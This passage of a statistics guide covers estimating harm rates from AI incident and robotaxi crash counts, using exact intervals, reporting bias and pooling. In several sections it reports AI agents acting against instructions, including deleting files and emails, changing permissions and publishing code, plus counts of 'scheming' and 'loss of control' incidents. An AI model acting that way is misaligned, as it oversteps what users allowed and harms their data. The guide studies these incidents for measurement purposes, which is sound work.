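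Whether the tests resemble real conversations matters more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built these evaluations around cases its existing models were handling badly, and warns that error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". So the 60% is probably far too high for ordinary conversations, as are the totals in the millions. Choosing cases this way may also exaggerate the improvement. A new model that is no better overall will still tend to do better on cases chosen because an old model failed them, since many of its own failures will be on other cases.

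This bias would have to be large to reverse the result. If the later figures are kept at 20% and 8%, the harm rate fell in 2025 as long as the older models gave bad replies in more than about 12% of relevant conversations. The result also depends on the doubtful assumption that other companies improved as much as OpenAI, whose share of use had fallen to about 60% by the end of 2025. If no other company improved, the 2025 rate would be about 0.44, a fall of 27% instead of the 44% implied by the published figures. Neither calculation allows for long conversations, where models tend to behave worse, as Mengesha and colleagues note.

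### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues give Mitigating a weight of 58.6%, Unclassifiable 31.6% and Escalating 9.8%. Their method puts the probability that exposure rose and the harm rate fell above 58.6%, and they then reduce it to get the weight for Mitigating.

The method treats each of the four estimates as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The analyst chooses an uncertainty factor $u$ such that 95% of the distribution lies between the estimate divided by $u$ and the estimate multiplied by $u$. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then $(\ln u)/1.96$. The researchers set $u$ by rough judgment at 2 for each harm total and 1.5 for each exposure total, which gives standard deviations of 0.354 and 0.207.

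The change in the harm rate, on the log scale, is $\ln(0.33/0.60)$, or about $-0.59$. If the four errors are independent, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{2\times0.354^2+2\times0.207^2}=0.58.$$

The harm rate has an 82.3% chance of falling, a 13.5% chance of rising and a 4.2% chance of staying flat, where flat means a change of less than about 5%. Exposure almost certainly rises.

The paper's appendix then applies a "directional-confidence adjustment". It subtracts the probability of a rise from the probability of a fall, which leaves 68.8%, and multiplies this by the same measure for exposure, which is almost 1. It divides the resulting 68.8% among the four trajectories in their original proportions, so Mitigating gets about 59% and Escalating about 10%. The remaining 31% goes to Unclassifiable. These figures match the published weights apart from small differences that rounding can explain.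 The adjustment is a reasonable way to discourage overconfidence, but the 58.6% for Mitigating is a score, and the stated assumptions imply a probability of 82%.

One of those assumptions is that the errors in harm and exposure are independent, but the researchers calculated one total from the other. If the factor of 2 for harm already includes the factor of 1.5 for exposure, the shared error cancels and the probability of a fall rises to 91%. The biggest doubt is still how well OpenAI's tests reflect real conversations, which no calculation with the four totals can resolve.

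The framework's self-driving vehicle example has firmer numbers. US regulators recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage is partly a guess, because Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated it from the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either share alone puts the 2025 rate between 4.4 and 7.5, still below the 2024 rate.

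### A fivefold rise in reports of scheming

Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no exposure figures for the 698 scheming incidents they found on X. They started from 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with a sign of trouble and contained a screenshot or chat link. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420 possibly relevant posts, from which a stronger model picked out 895 as credible. The number of incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first 32 days, starting on 12 October 2025, to 319 in the last 32 days, ending on 12 March 2026.

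The rise is too large and steady to be luck. The researchers compared the two periods with a Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every day in one period with every day in the other and measures how often the later day has the higher count. The later day was higher in about 99% of the 1,024 pairings. They also fitted a Poisson regression to all 152 days and found growth of about 47% a month.

To allow for growing discussion of the subject, the researchers used the number of posts that passed the first screening as a denominator. That number grew only 1.7-fold, so incidents per post nearly tripled. When they added it and the number of negative posts about AI to the regression, the estimated growth in incidents fell to roughly 27% a month. The p-value for this remaining trend was less than one in a billion under the Poisson model and 0.006 under a model that allows for overdispersion.

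Dividing by 1.7 corrects for a general increase in posting about AI misbehaviour, but not for growth in the use of agents. Many of the incidents involve agents that delete files, change permissions or publish code, and complaints about a chatbot's tone are weak evidence of how many people were running such agents. OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, appeared in November 2025, and several agentic coding models followed. After the correction, a 2.9-fold increase remains. If people ran 2.9 times as many agent tasks in the last month as in the first, the rate of harm per task did not change.

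That much growth is possible. General use of frontier AI would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in four months at the average pace of Trout and colleagues' index, and use of agents may well have grown faster.

Posting habits may also have changed in ways that the volume of posts doesn't capture. One story, about an OpenClaw agent deleting a user's emails, produced 112 of the 895 credible posts. The researchers counted it once, but other users who see a story like that also learn what to look for and have reason to expect an audience for their own screenshots. A higher share of posts would then contain good evidence, even if agents behaved no worse. Dividing by the number of posts about scheming could also overcorrect, because scheming causes some of those posts, and the division therefore removes part of any real increase.

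The p-values also rely on the weak assumption that days are independent once the model has allowed for the trend. A viral story or a new release raises the count for several days in a row, so 152 days contain less information than 152 independent observations. Modelling this dependence would make the p-values more accurate, but it couldn't separate the harm rate from exposure and reporting. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept this, and list wider deployment and changed reporting as possible explanations for the trend.

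### Limits on the effect of under-reporting

An analyst who doesn't know the reporting probability $r$ may still be able to put limits on it. If $N$ is the recorded count and $r$ lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the true number of events lies between $N/r_{\max}$ and $N/r_{\min}$, ignoring chance variation. Since $r$ cannot exceed 1, the true number is always at least $N$ if the record contains no false or duplicate reports.

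The FBI received about 62,000 complaints in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency-investment fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. At that rate, the FBI's complaints would imply about 1.3 million victims. The surveys are old and cover other kinds of fraud, however. If the true share is between half and double 4.8%, the number of victims is between about 650,000 and 2.6 million. This range covers all victims of the fraud, whether or not they encountered a deepfake.

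For trends, an analyst needs limits only on how much reporting changed. Let $R$ be the growth in the recorded count divided by the growth in exposure. If the reporting probability rose or fell by no more than a factor of $k$, the harm rate changed by a factor between

$$\frac{R}{k}\quad\text{and}\quad kR.$$

The direction of the trend is clear only if both limits fall on the same side of 1. It is often easier to work backward and ask how much reporting would have to have changed to account for all of the apparent change in the harm rate.

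| Comparison | Growth in count | Growth in exposure | Change in reporting that would leave the harm rate unchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| AI Incident Database, 2024 to 2025 | 1.55 | 1.5 (invented) | 4% rise |
| Scheming reports on X, over four months | 4.9 | 1.6 (assumed) | threefold rise |
| Self-driving crashes, 2024 to 2025 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 42% fall |
| Public AI incidents against company spending, 2023 to 2025 | 2.2 | 25 | 91% fall |

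Reporting could change by 4% in any year, so the first comparison provides almost no evidence about the harm rate. Crash reporting is compulsory, so a 42% fall in reporting would be surprising unless the rules changed, which an analyst should check. A 91% fall in the reporting of public incidents is more plausible than it sounds, because journalists who routinely wrote about chatbot blunders in 2023 had little reason to do so in 2025. How reassuring the last row is depends on how much one thinks their interest fell and on whether spending is a fair measure of exposure.

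### Estimating missing incidents from overlapping lists

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes give an estimate of how many cases both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are already marked. If most are, the first batch probably included most of the population.

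For incidents, let database A hold $n_A$ incidents and database B hold $n_B$, with $m$ in both. The share of B's incidents that A also holds, $m/n_B$, is an estimate of A's reporting probability. That probability is also $n_A$ divided by the true total, so the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}.$$

In an invented example, A holds 60 incidents, B holds 40, and 30 appear in both. Together they contain 70 different incidents. The formula gives an estimated total of $60\times40/30=80$, which would leave 10 missing from both.

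The method assumes that both databases draw on the same set of incidents, that the analyst matches records correctly, that every incident has the same chance of entering a given list, and that appearing in one list doesn't change the chance of appearing in the other. Matching errors can change the estimate greatly. If the analyst fails to recognise half of the shared incidents, $m$ drops to 15 and the estimated total doubles to 160. With sparse data, $m$ may be only 2 or 3, and a single missed match changes the estimate by a third or more.

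Shared news sources break the last two assumptions. Suppose 240 harmful events occurred, newspapers covered 80 of them, and both databases rely entirely on newspapers. Database A contains 60 of the 80 and B contains 40, with the expected overlap of 30. The formula correctly estimates that newspapers covered 80 events, but treating 80 as the total number of harms would leave out the other 160. The problem is worse when one database copies from the other. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so comparing the two would suggest that neither misses anything.

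With three or more lists, an analyst can model some of the dependence among them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) analyses a database of 1,562 deadly incidents with 25,712 deaths or disappearances. It sorts the sources behind each record into four kinds: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Its model assumes that incidents belong to a few hidden classes, which differ in how likely each kind of source is to report them, and lets these probabilities vary with time and the number of deaths. The resulting 95% ranges are 2,170 to 2,952 incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths.

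According to these estimates, the database includes 53% to 72% of the incidents but 62% to 81% of the deaths, because larger disasters are more likely to be reported. The same is probably true of AI harms. If so, an analyst who scales up a count of incidents to allow for unreported ones, then multiplies by the average recorded harm, will overestimate the total harm, because the unreported incidents tend to be smaller.

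Applying this approach to AI would require sources that detect harm in different ways, such as court filings, insurance claims, hospital records and company logs. Another collection of news stories would add little. Even a flexible model can't detect a class of harm that no source ever reports. Zens and Sigman also had to rely on the database's staff to list every kind of source that covered an incident, and a missing source label makes the overlap between sources look smaller than it was.

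### Comparing crashes without mileage

Some comparisons need no exposure figure at all. Few operators of self-driving cars publish their mileage, but all of them must report crashes to US regulators. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, therefore asks whether the mix of crash types differs between automated and human-driven vehicles. If a fleet has expected counts $Eh_1r_1$ for one type of crash and $Eh_2r_2$ for another, their ratio is

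$$\frac{h_1r_1}{h_2r_2},$$

and the mileage cancels. Reporting cancels too, but only if it favours one type over the other to the same degree in both kinds of vehicle.

That condition fails in the raw data, because operators must report minor contacts that human drivers would never report to the police. Jang compared operators' reports from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes, and set aside the minor ones in two ways. The first kept only crashes with an injury, a deployed airbag or a towed vehicle. The second used a language model to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Two differences held under every definition. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.23 to 0.46 times the human share), and so were single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times).

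Backing crashes show how a severity filter can create a misleading finding. They looked ten times as common among driverless vehicles when any tow counted as a sign of severity. But operators often tow a driverless car because it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, the driverless group had no backing crashes left.

The comparison doesn't measure how often vehicles crash. In a hypothetical example, two fleets drive the same distance. The first has 20 single-vehicle crashes and 80 others, and the second has 20 and 180. Single-vehicle crashes make up 20% of the first fleet's total and 10% of the second's, even though both fleets have them at the same rate and the second fleet crashes twice as often overall.

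Jang comes a little closer to a rate by using quasi-induced exposure, a method that treats the vehicles hit from behind as a stand-in for the traffic on the road, on the assumption that any vehicle may be hit by chance. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle 0.121 times as often as they were hit (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers.

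But if driverless cars brake abruptly, other drivers will hit them more often, and the ratio will make the driverless cars look more careful than they are. To check for this, Jang compared how often automated vehicles and human-driven vehicles in the same position were stationary at the moment of impact. The automated vehicles were stationary far more often in sideswipes and junction crashes, but less often in rear-end crashes (52% against 65%). This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison would miss cars that braked hard and were still moving when hit.

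## Exact intervals and tests for small counts

A small count leaves the harm rate uncertain even when an analyst knows the exposure exactly and the record is complete, because chance has a large effect on the count. The formula that introductory courses teach for this uncertainty fails when there are only a few events. Exact methods still work, and an analyst can apply them in a spreadsheet.

### Why the usual formula fails

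The usual formula uses a normal approximation, treating the count as if it followed a bell curve. A Poisson count of $k$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k}$, so the 95% interval is $k\pm1.96\sqrt{k}$. For 3 events this gives −0.39 to 6.39. The lower limit is impossible and the upper limit is too low, because the distribution of a small Poisson count stops at zero and has a long right tail. For zero events the interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that a system with no failures so far can never fail.

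These intervals also miss the true value far too often. If the true average is 3 events, the interval contains 3 only when the count is from 2 to 8, which happens 80% of the time. If the true average is 1, coverage drops to 63%, mainly because the count is zero 37% of the time.

### Exact limits

The Garwood interval, which dates from 1936, works directly from Poisson probabilities. The lower limit $\mu_L$ is the average at which a count of $k$ or more would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper limit $\mu_U$ is the average at which a count of $k$ or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%:

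$$\sum_{j=k}^{\infty}\frac{\mu_L^{\,j}e^{-\mu_L}}{j!}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{\mu_U^{\,j}e^{-\mu_U}}{j!}=0.025.$$

Nobody has to solve these equations by hand, because they have a solution in terms of the chi-squared distribution:

$$\mu_L=\tfrac12\,\chi^2_{0.025,\;2k},\qquad \mu_U=\tfrac12\,\chi^2_{0.975,\;2k+2}.$$

Here $\chi^2_{q,d}$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom falls below with probability $q$. If $k$ is 0, the lower limit is 0.

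| Events | Normal approximation | Exact 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.69 |
| 1 | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 2 | −0.77 to 4.77 | 0.24 to 7.22 |
| 3 | −0.39 to 6.39 | 0.62 to 8.77 |
| 5 | 0.62 to 9.38 | 1.62 to 11.67 |
| 10 | 3.80 to 16.20 | 4.80 to 18.39 |
| 20 | 11.23 to 28.77 | 12.22 to 30.89 |
| 100 | 80.4 to 119.6 | 81.4 to 121.6 |

Dividing both limits by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. The two methods nearly agree by 100 events. At 3 events, the exact upper limit is 14 times the exact lower limit.

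The Clopper–Pearson interval applies the same reasoning to the binomial distribution, for cases where there is a definite number of trials $n$. Its limits are quantiles of the beta distribution:

$$p_L=B_{0.025}(k,\;n-k+1),\qquad p_U=B_{0.975}(k+1,\;n-k).$$

The earlier interval for 3 deletions in 1,000 tasks uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which almost agrees with the Poisson limits in that case. The choice of method matters more when there are few trials. For 3 failures in 15 trials, Clopper–Pearson gives 4% to 48%, whereas dividing the Poisson limits by 15 gives 4% to 58%. The Poisson interval is too wide here because the Poisson model allows for more than 15 failures in 15 trials.

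### Narrower alternatives

Exact intervals are conservative, meaning they cover the true value more often than their stated confidence level requires. Because counts are whole numbers, no simple rule can give exactly 95% coverage at every average. The coverage of the 95% Garwood interval never falls below 95%, so it is usually higher. For example, if the true average is 3, the interval covers it 98.8% of the time.

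Some statisticians think exact intervals waste information and prefer mid-p intervals, which include only half the probability of the observed count when working out each tail. For 3 events, the mid-p limits are 0.76 and 8.16. The coverage of mid-p intervals is usually closer to 95%, but it can fall below that, as it does at a true average of 3, where it is 91.7%. An analyst who has to guarantee an error rate, say for a safety standard, should use the exact limits. Someone who wants a fair picture of the uncertainty can reasonably use mid-p.

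Bayesian intervals are also narrower. A convenient prior for a Poisson rate is the gamma distribution, with two numbers $a$ and $b$ that behave like $a$ events already seen in $b$ units of exposure. After $k$ events in an exposure of $E$, the posterior is another gamma distribution, with $a+k$ events in $b+E$ units. Analysts who want the prior to have little influence set $b$ to 0 and $a$ to something small. For 3 events, the resulting 95% intervals are:

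- 0.62 to 7.22 with $a=0$
- 0.84 to 8.01 with $a=\tfrac12$, a common default that goes by the name of the Jeffreys prior
- 1.09 to 8.77 with $a=1$

The exact interval takes its lower limit from $a=0$ and its upper limit from $a=1$, which also shows why it is wide. No value of $a$ is neutral, and with so few events, choosing $a=1$ instead of $a=1/2$ noticeably changes the result.

### When the count is zero

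Suppose a system has had no harmful events in an exposure of $E$. If its true rate is $\lambda$, the probability of such a clean record is $e^{-\lambda E}$. The rate at which this probability falls to 5% is

$$\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{E}=\frac{2.996}{E}\approx\frac{3}{E}.$$

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate after zero events is 3 divided by the exposure. For $n$ separate trials, the exact limit is the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which is close to $3/n$ unless $n$ is small. With 15 trials, the exact limit is 18% and the rule gives 20%.

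The limit is one-sided. The table above gives 3.69 for zero events because its intervals leave 2.5% in each tail. A zero count has no lower tail, so most analysts put the whole 5% in the upper tail. They should say so, because the two-sided limit is 23% higher.

The rule also makes published limits easy to check. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of Waymo's driverless cars over 7.14 million miles and gives a 95% upper limit of 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles for zero deaths over that distance. But $3/7.14$ is 0.42 deaths per *million* miles, or 42 per 100 million, so the published limit is too low by a factor of 100.

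The error changes the conclusion. According to the same paper, US roads had 1.24 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. A limit of 0.42 would show that the cars' death rate is at most about a third of that. The correct limit is 34 times the national rate, so it doesn't show whether the cars are safer or more dangerous than average. This fits the paper's statement that a comparison of deaths requires hundreds of millions more miles. Even with no deaths, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles to bring the limit down to 1.24.

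### Tesla's 380,000 miles

In July 2026 Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles with no safety monitor in the car and "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. The company's head of AI software presented this as evidence that cameras alone are enough for safe driving.

The rule of three gives an upper limit of $2.996/0.38$, or 7.9 incidents per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an insurance institute's study in which human drivers had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles. The upper limit is almost twice this rate, so we cannot conclude from the record that Tesla's cars are safer. At the human rate, the expected number of crashes over this distance is $4.06\times0.38=1.54$, and the probability of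 none is $e^{-1.54}$, or 21%.

Other benchmarks lead to the same conclusion. The Live in the Future blog post *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* uses human crash rates from Waymo's research. At 2.78 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have no injury crashes in 380,000 miles 35% of the time. At 4.85 police-reported crashes per million miles, they would have none 16% of the time.

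The record still provides some evidence about Tesla's safety. A fleet with twice the human crash rate would have had only a 4.6% chance of driving 380,000 miles without a crash. A fleet as safe as Waymo's, which had 1.28 crashes per million miles in the insurance institute's study, would have had a 61% chance. After seeing this record, someone who had thought Tesla equally likely to match Waymo or human drivers should put the probability that it matches Waymo at about 74%.

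That is generous to Tesla, because its zero and the human rate are based on different definitions of a crash. Tesla did not define "notable", and said that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". The human rate includes drivers whose stationary cars are hit hard enough to warrant a police report, whoever was at fault. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) found two such collisions in regulatory filings for June, both involving unsupervised Teslas in Texas. If both were serious enough to count, Tesla's rate becomes 5.3 per million miles, with an exact 95% interval from 0.6 to 19.

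Two earlier reports don't fit Tesla's description. In May a Tesla turned into a car park and hit a metal chain at 5 mph, and a remote operator drove another into a tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Electrek does not say whether either car had a safety monitor on board, which determines whether the collisions belong in the count. Collisions this slow would probably not be police-reportable anyway.

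The driving locations also differ. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* notes that Tesla often limited its service to outlying areas, where an average human driver might also crash less. The choice of date poses a subtler problem. The rule of three assumes that nobody picked the exposure by looking at the results, but a company that publishes only while its record is clean will always report zero, whatever its true rate.

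Tesla's cars have since driven much further. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by October they had covered 438,000 miles without a monitor in a single week in Austin. *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (DoNews, 2026) summarises Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, which covers about 3.1 million miles up to 18 October. The safety report lists no injuries and no airbag deployments, where Tesla would expect 9 injury crashes and 4 airbag deployments from human drivers.

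This is much stronger evidence. If 9 injury crashes is the right expectation, the probability of none is $e^{-9}$, about 1 in 8,000. Even if the benchmark were three times too high for Tesla's routes, the probability of none would be only 5%. But the result concerns injuries, and the fleet may do worse on minor collisions. In the critical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) argues from the regulator's latest data that robotaxi crashes have been rising faster than miles.

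A single incident would lengthen Tesla's wait but would not restart it, contrary to another warning in Live in the Future. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 3.00 events after a count of 0, 4.74 after 1 and 6.30 after 2. To show a rate below 2.78 per million miles, Tesla needs 1.08 million miles with no injury crash or 1.71 million with one. But an analyst who checks the limit every week and stops at the first success will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance to get a good result by luck.

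### Comparing two counts

A comparison between two periods, companies or products has to allow for chance in both counts. The standard exact method starts from the total. Let the two counts be $k_1$ and $k_2$, with exposures $E_1$ and $E_2$ and recorded rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. If both counts follow the Poisson model, then among the $k_1+k_2$ events the number in the second group follows a binomial distribution, where each event has the probability

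$$\pi=\frac{E_2\lambda_2}{E_1\lambda_1+E_2\lambda_2}$$

of belonging to the second group. If the exposures and rates are equal, $\pi$ is one half, and each event is like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For an interval, the analyst computes Clopper–Pearson limits for $\pi$ and converts each into a ratio of rates:

$$\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{E_1}{E_2}.$$

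The rise from 2 to 6 individual cases involving chatbots and self-harm in the AI Incident Database has a p-value of 0.29, because eight fair coin flips split 6–2 or more unevenly 29% of the time. The ratio is 3, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 30. With equal exposures, even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.06, so a category needs at least six events in total before this test can produce a p-value below 0.05.

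### Did loss of control double in July 2026?

Chance error is much smaller with hundreds of events, and the other problems become easier to see. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in the UK, collects posts on X in which users describe AI systems acting against their instructions. In late August 2026 it reported a sharp rise, leading to headlines such as The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The counts were 158 cases in June and 306 in July (Sina, *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%*, 2026).

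The ratio is 1.94, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 2.4. Adjusting for July's extra day only lowers the ratio to 1.87. If the recorded rate had stayed the same, the probability of such an uneven split would be less than one in a billion. Sina gives the increase as 93.67%, but the interval runs from 59% to 136%, so the data don't justify two decimal places.

All of this assumes that the cases are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for the earlier scheming reports on X. The simplest correction is to assume that the variance is $\varphi$ times the mean, where $\varphi$ is the overdispersion factor. The logarithm of the ratio then has a standard error of approximately

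$$\sqrt{\varphi\left(\frac{1}{k_1}+\frac{1}{k_2}\right)}.$$

Setting $\varphi=1$ gives the ordinary Poisson case, where the standard error for June and July is 0.098. With $\varphi=5$, the standard error is 0.219 and the interval widens to about 1.3 to 3.0. This is equivalent to having about 93 independent cases instead of 464. The variance would have to be about 12 times the mean before the interval included no change.

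Two months are not enough to estimate $\varphi$. With $m$ comparable periods, whose counts $x_i$ have an average of $\bar x$, the usual estimate is

$$\hat\varphi=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\bar x}.$$

Earlier data from the Observatory suggest that the factor could be well above 5. According to Sina, the previous peak was in March, at an average of 10.5 recorded cases a day. The average was down to 5.3 in June and rose to 9.9 in July. Treating March, June and July as three ordinary months gives a $\hat\varphi$ of about 30 and an interval of 0.7 to 5.5 for the July increase. These figures overstate the variation, because March was chosen for being a peak. But judging whether July is part of a long-term rise requires comparing it with the usual variation between months, which is large.

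Comparing July with June also makes July look more alarming than comparing it with March would. The record came slightly later, with 338 cases in the 30 days to 7 August. If the March peak was also a 30-day average, it represents about 315 cases. The new peak is then 1.07 times the March peak, with a Poisson interval from 0.92 to 1.25, so the new record may be due to chance alone.

The test shows that the Observatory recorded cases at a higher rate in July than in June, by more than independent Poisson variation can explain. It can't separate worse behaviour by AI systems from wider use or more reporting. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports that the Observatory itself acknowledges this. The July rise calls for the same caution as the fall between March and June, which few people would take to mean that AI agents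 were misbehaving half as often.

News coverage of one incident count can be counted as an incident in another. The OECD's monitor created an entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, from coverage of the Observatory's count, and its software classified the entry as an incident.

### Small experiments: Fisher, Barnard and Boschloo

Controlled tests don't depend on people reporting incidents, but they are often small. In an invented example, a company runs two versions of an agent on 15 tasks each. The old version deletes files without permission in 4 runs and the new version in none. The Clopper–Pearson intervals are 8% to 55% for the old version and 0% to 22% for the new one. The company can't tell from the overlap between these intervals whether the two rates differ, so it needs to test the difference directly.

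Fisher's exact test takes the total of 4 deletions as given. If the versions are equally risky, the 4 bad runs could be any 4 of the 30. There are 27,405 ways to choose them, of which 1,365 put all four in the old version's group and another 1,365 put them all in the new version's. The two-sided p-value is

$$\frac{1365+1365}{27405}=0.0996.$$

Barnard's test fixes only the size of each group. Assuming that both versions have the same probability $p$ of a deletion, it adds up the probabilities of every result at least as extreme as the observed one, including results with a different total number of deletions. Since $p$ is unknown, the p-value is the largest sum over all possible values of $p$. "Extreme" usually means that the difference between the two proportions is large compared with its standard error. Boschloo's test works the same way, but measures extremeness by Fisher's p-value. In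 this example, both tests add up the probabilities of the same set of results. The sum is largest when $p$ is about 0.2, which gives a p-value of 0.043 for both tests.

The company can therefore call the improvement significant or not, depending on which test it uses. Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about which is right. Critics of Fisher's test object that the total number of deletions was not fixed in this experiment, since another 30 runs might have produced 2 deletions or 7. Treating the total as fixed leaves very few possible p-values, which makes the test overcautious. With 15 runs in each group and a threshold of 5%, Fisher's test gives a false positive less than 2% of the time. Boschloo's test is always at least as likely as Fisher's to detect a real difference, and is often more likely to.

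R. A. Fisher answered that the total provides almost no evidence about which version is safer, but a good deal about how informative the experiment was. George Barnard's 0.043 is an average over experiments with different totals. If the versions are equally risky, results this extreme have a probability of 10% when the total is 4 and 1.7% when it is 6. When the total is 3 or less, no result is extreme enough to count. The company knows that its total was 4, so the low probabilities from the other totals describe experiments it did not run. Barnard accepted this argument and abandoned his own test within a few years of proposing it, though many statisticians still recommend it.

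Barnard's or Boschloo's test is a reasonable choice when the experimenter fixes the group sizes and cares about long-run error rates. The experimenter should choose the test before seeing the data, to avoid trying them all and reporting the smallest p-value. Another option is the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which gives 0.0498 here. A few more runs of each version would be more useful than debating which test to use, since every test relies on the same evidence of 4 failures against none.

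### How many events it takes to detect a doubling

A test can also miss a real change. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change of a given size, and many researchers aim for 80%. Suppose that two periods have equal exposure and that the recorded rate doubles, so that the expected counts are $\mu$ and $2\mu$. The logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/\mu+1/(2\mu)}$. For 80% power with a two-sided 5% test, the true change on the log scale, $\ln 2$, has to be $1.96+0.84=2.80$ standard errors. Solving for $\mu$ gives

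$$\mu=\frac{1.5\times2.80^2}{(\ln 2)^2}\approx24.5,$$

which means about 24 events in the first period and 49 in the second, or 73 in all. For a rate that grows by a factor of $\theta$, the total is

$$\frac{2.80^2\,(1+\theta)^2}{\theta\,(\ln\theta)^2}.$$

Overdispersion multiplies this total by $\varphi$.

| True change in the rate | Total events needed | If the variance is five times the mean |
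|---|---:|---:|
| 20% rise | 950 | 4,800 |
| 50% rise | 200 | 1,000 |
| Doubling | 73 | 370 |
| Tripling | 35 | 170 |

Few categories of AI incident come close to these numbers. The 362 incidents in all of 2025 average only about 15 for each of MIT's subdomains. If the recorded rate in an average subdomain doubled in 2026, and incidents were independent, a test would detect the change a little less than 60% of the time. In a subdomain that started with 5 incidents, it would detect a doubling less than a quarter of the time. A finding of "no significant increase" in such a small category is therefore almost no evidence that the rate stayed the same.

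## Pooling groups that each have little data

A group with too few events to reveal a doubling of its rate may still resemble other groups that have more. An analyst with data on several groups, such as cities, companies or versions of an agent, can estimate their rates in three ways. The first is to estimate each group's rate from its own events alone, which gives very noisy results when events are few. The second is to divide the total number of events by the total exposure and use that rate for every group. This estimate is precise, but wrong for any group whose true rate is different. The third, partial pooling, pulls each group's separate estimate towards the common average, more strongly when the group has less data.

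### The gamma-Poisson model

The simplest version uses the gamma prior from the previous section, but as a description of how true harm rates vary between groups. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in place of $a$ and $b$, its density at a rate $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta\lambda}$. Under the Poisson model, the probability of $y$ events in an exposure of $E$ is proportional to $\lambda^{y}e^{-E\lambda}$. Multiplying the two gives the posterior:

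$$\lambda^{\alpha+y-1}\,e^{-(\beta+E)\lambda}.$$

This is again a gamma distribution, and its mean is

$$\frac{\alpha+y}{\beta+E}.$$

In an invented example, experience with many self-driving fleets suggests $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=2$ million miles. The average fleet then has $4/2=2$ crashes per million miles, and the true rates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt4/2=1$. Three new fleets report their results:

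| Fleet | Crashes | Million miles | Raw rate (exact 95% interval) | Partially pooled rate (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0 (0 to 9.2) | 1.67 (0.45 to 3.65) |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 6 (1.2 to 17.5) | 2.8 (1.1 to 5.2) |
| C | 60 | 40 | 1.5 (1.1 to 1.9) | 1.52 (1.2 to 1.9) |

A single estimate for all three fleets would be 1.54, which comes almost entirely from fleet C's record. Partial pooling barely changes C's rate, but it more than halves B's and raises A's above zero. The fleet with the lowest rate is then C instead of A, because A's 400,000 miles without a crash are only weak evidence of a low crash rate.

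Insurers have used the same formula for decades under the name of credibility. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the group's own rate and the common average:

$$\frac{\alpha+y}{\beta+E}=\frac{E}{E+\beta}\times\frac{y}{E}+\frac{\beta}{E+\beta}\times\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

The weight on the group's own record, $E/(E+\beta)$, is called its credibility. It is 17% for fleet A, 20% for B and 95% for C. A fleet's own record and the common average get equal weight when the fleet has driven $\beta$ miles, here 2 million.

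### Estimating the prior from the groups

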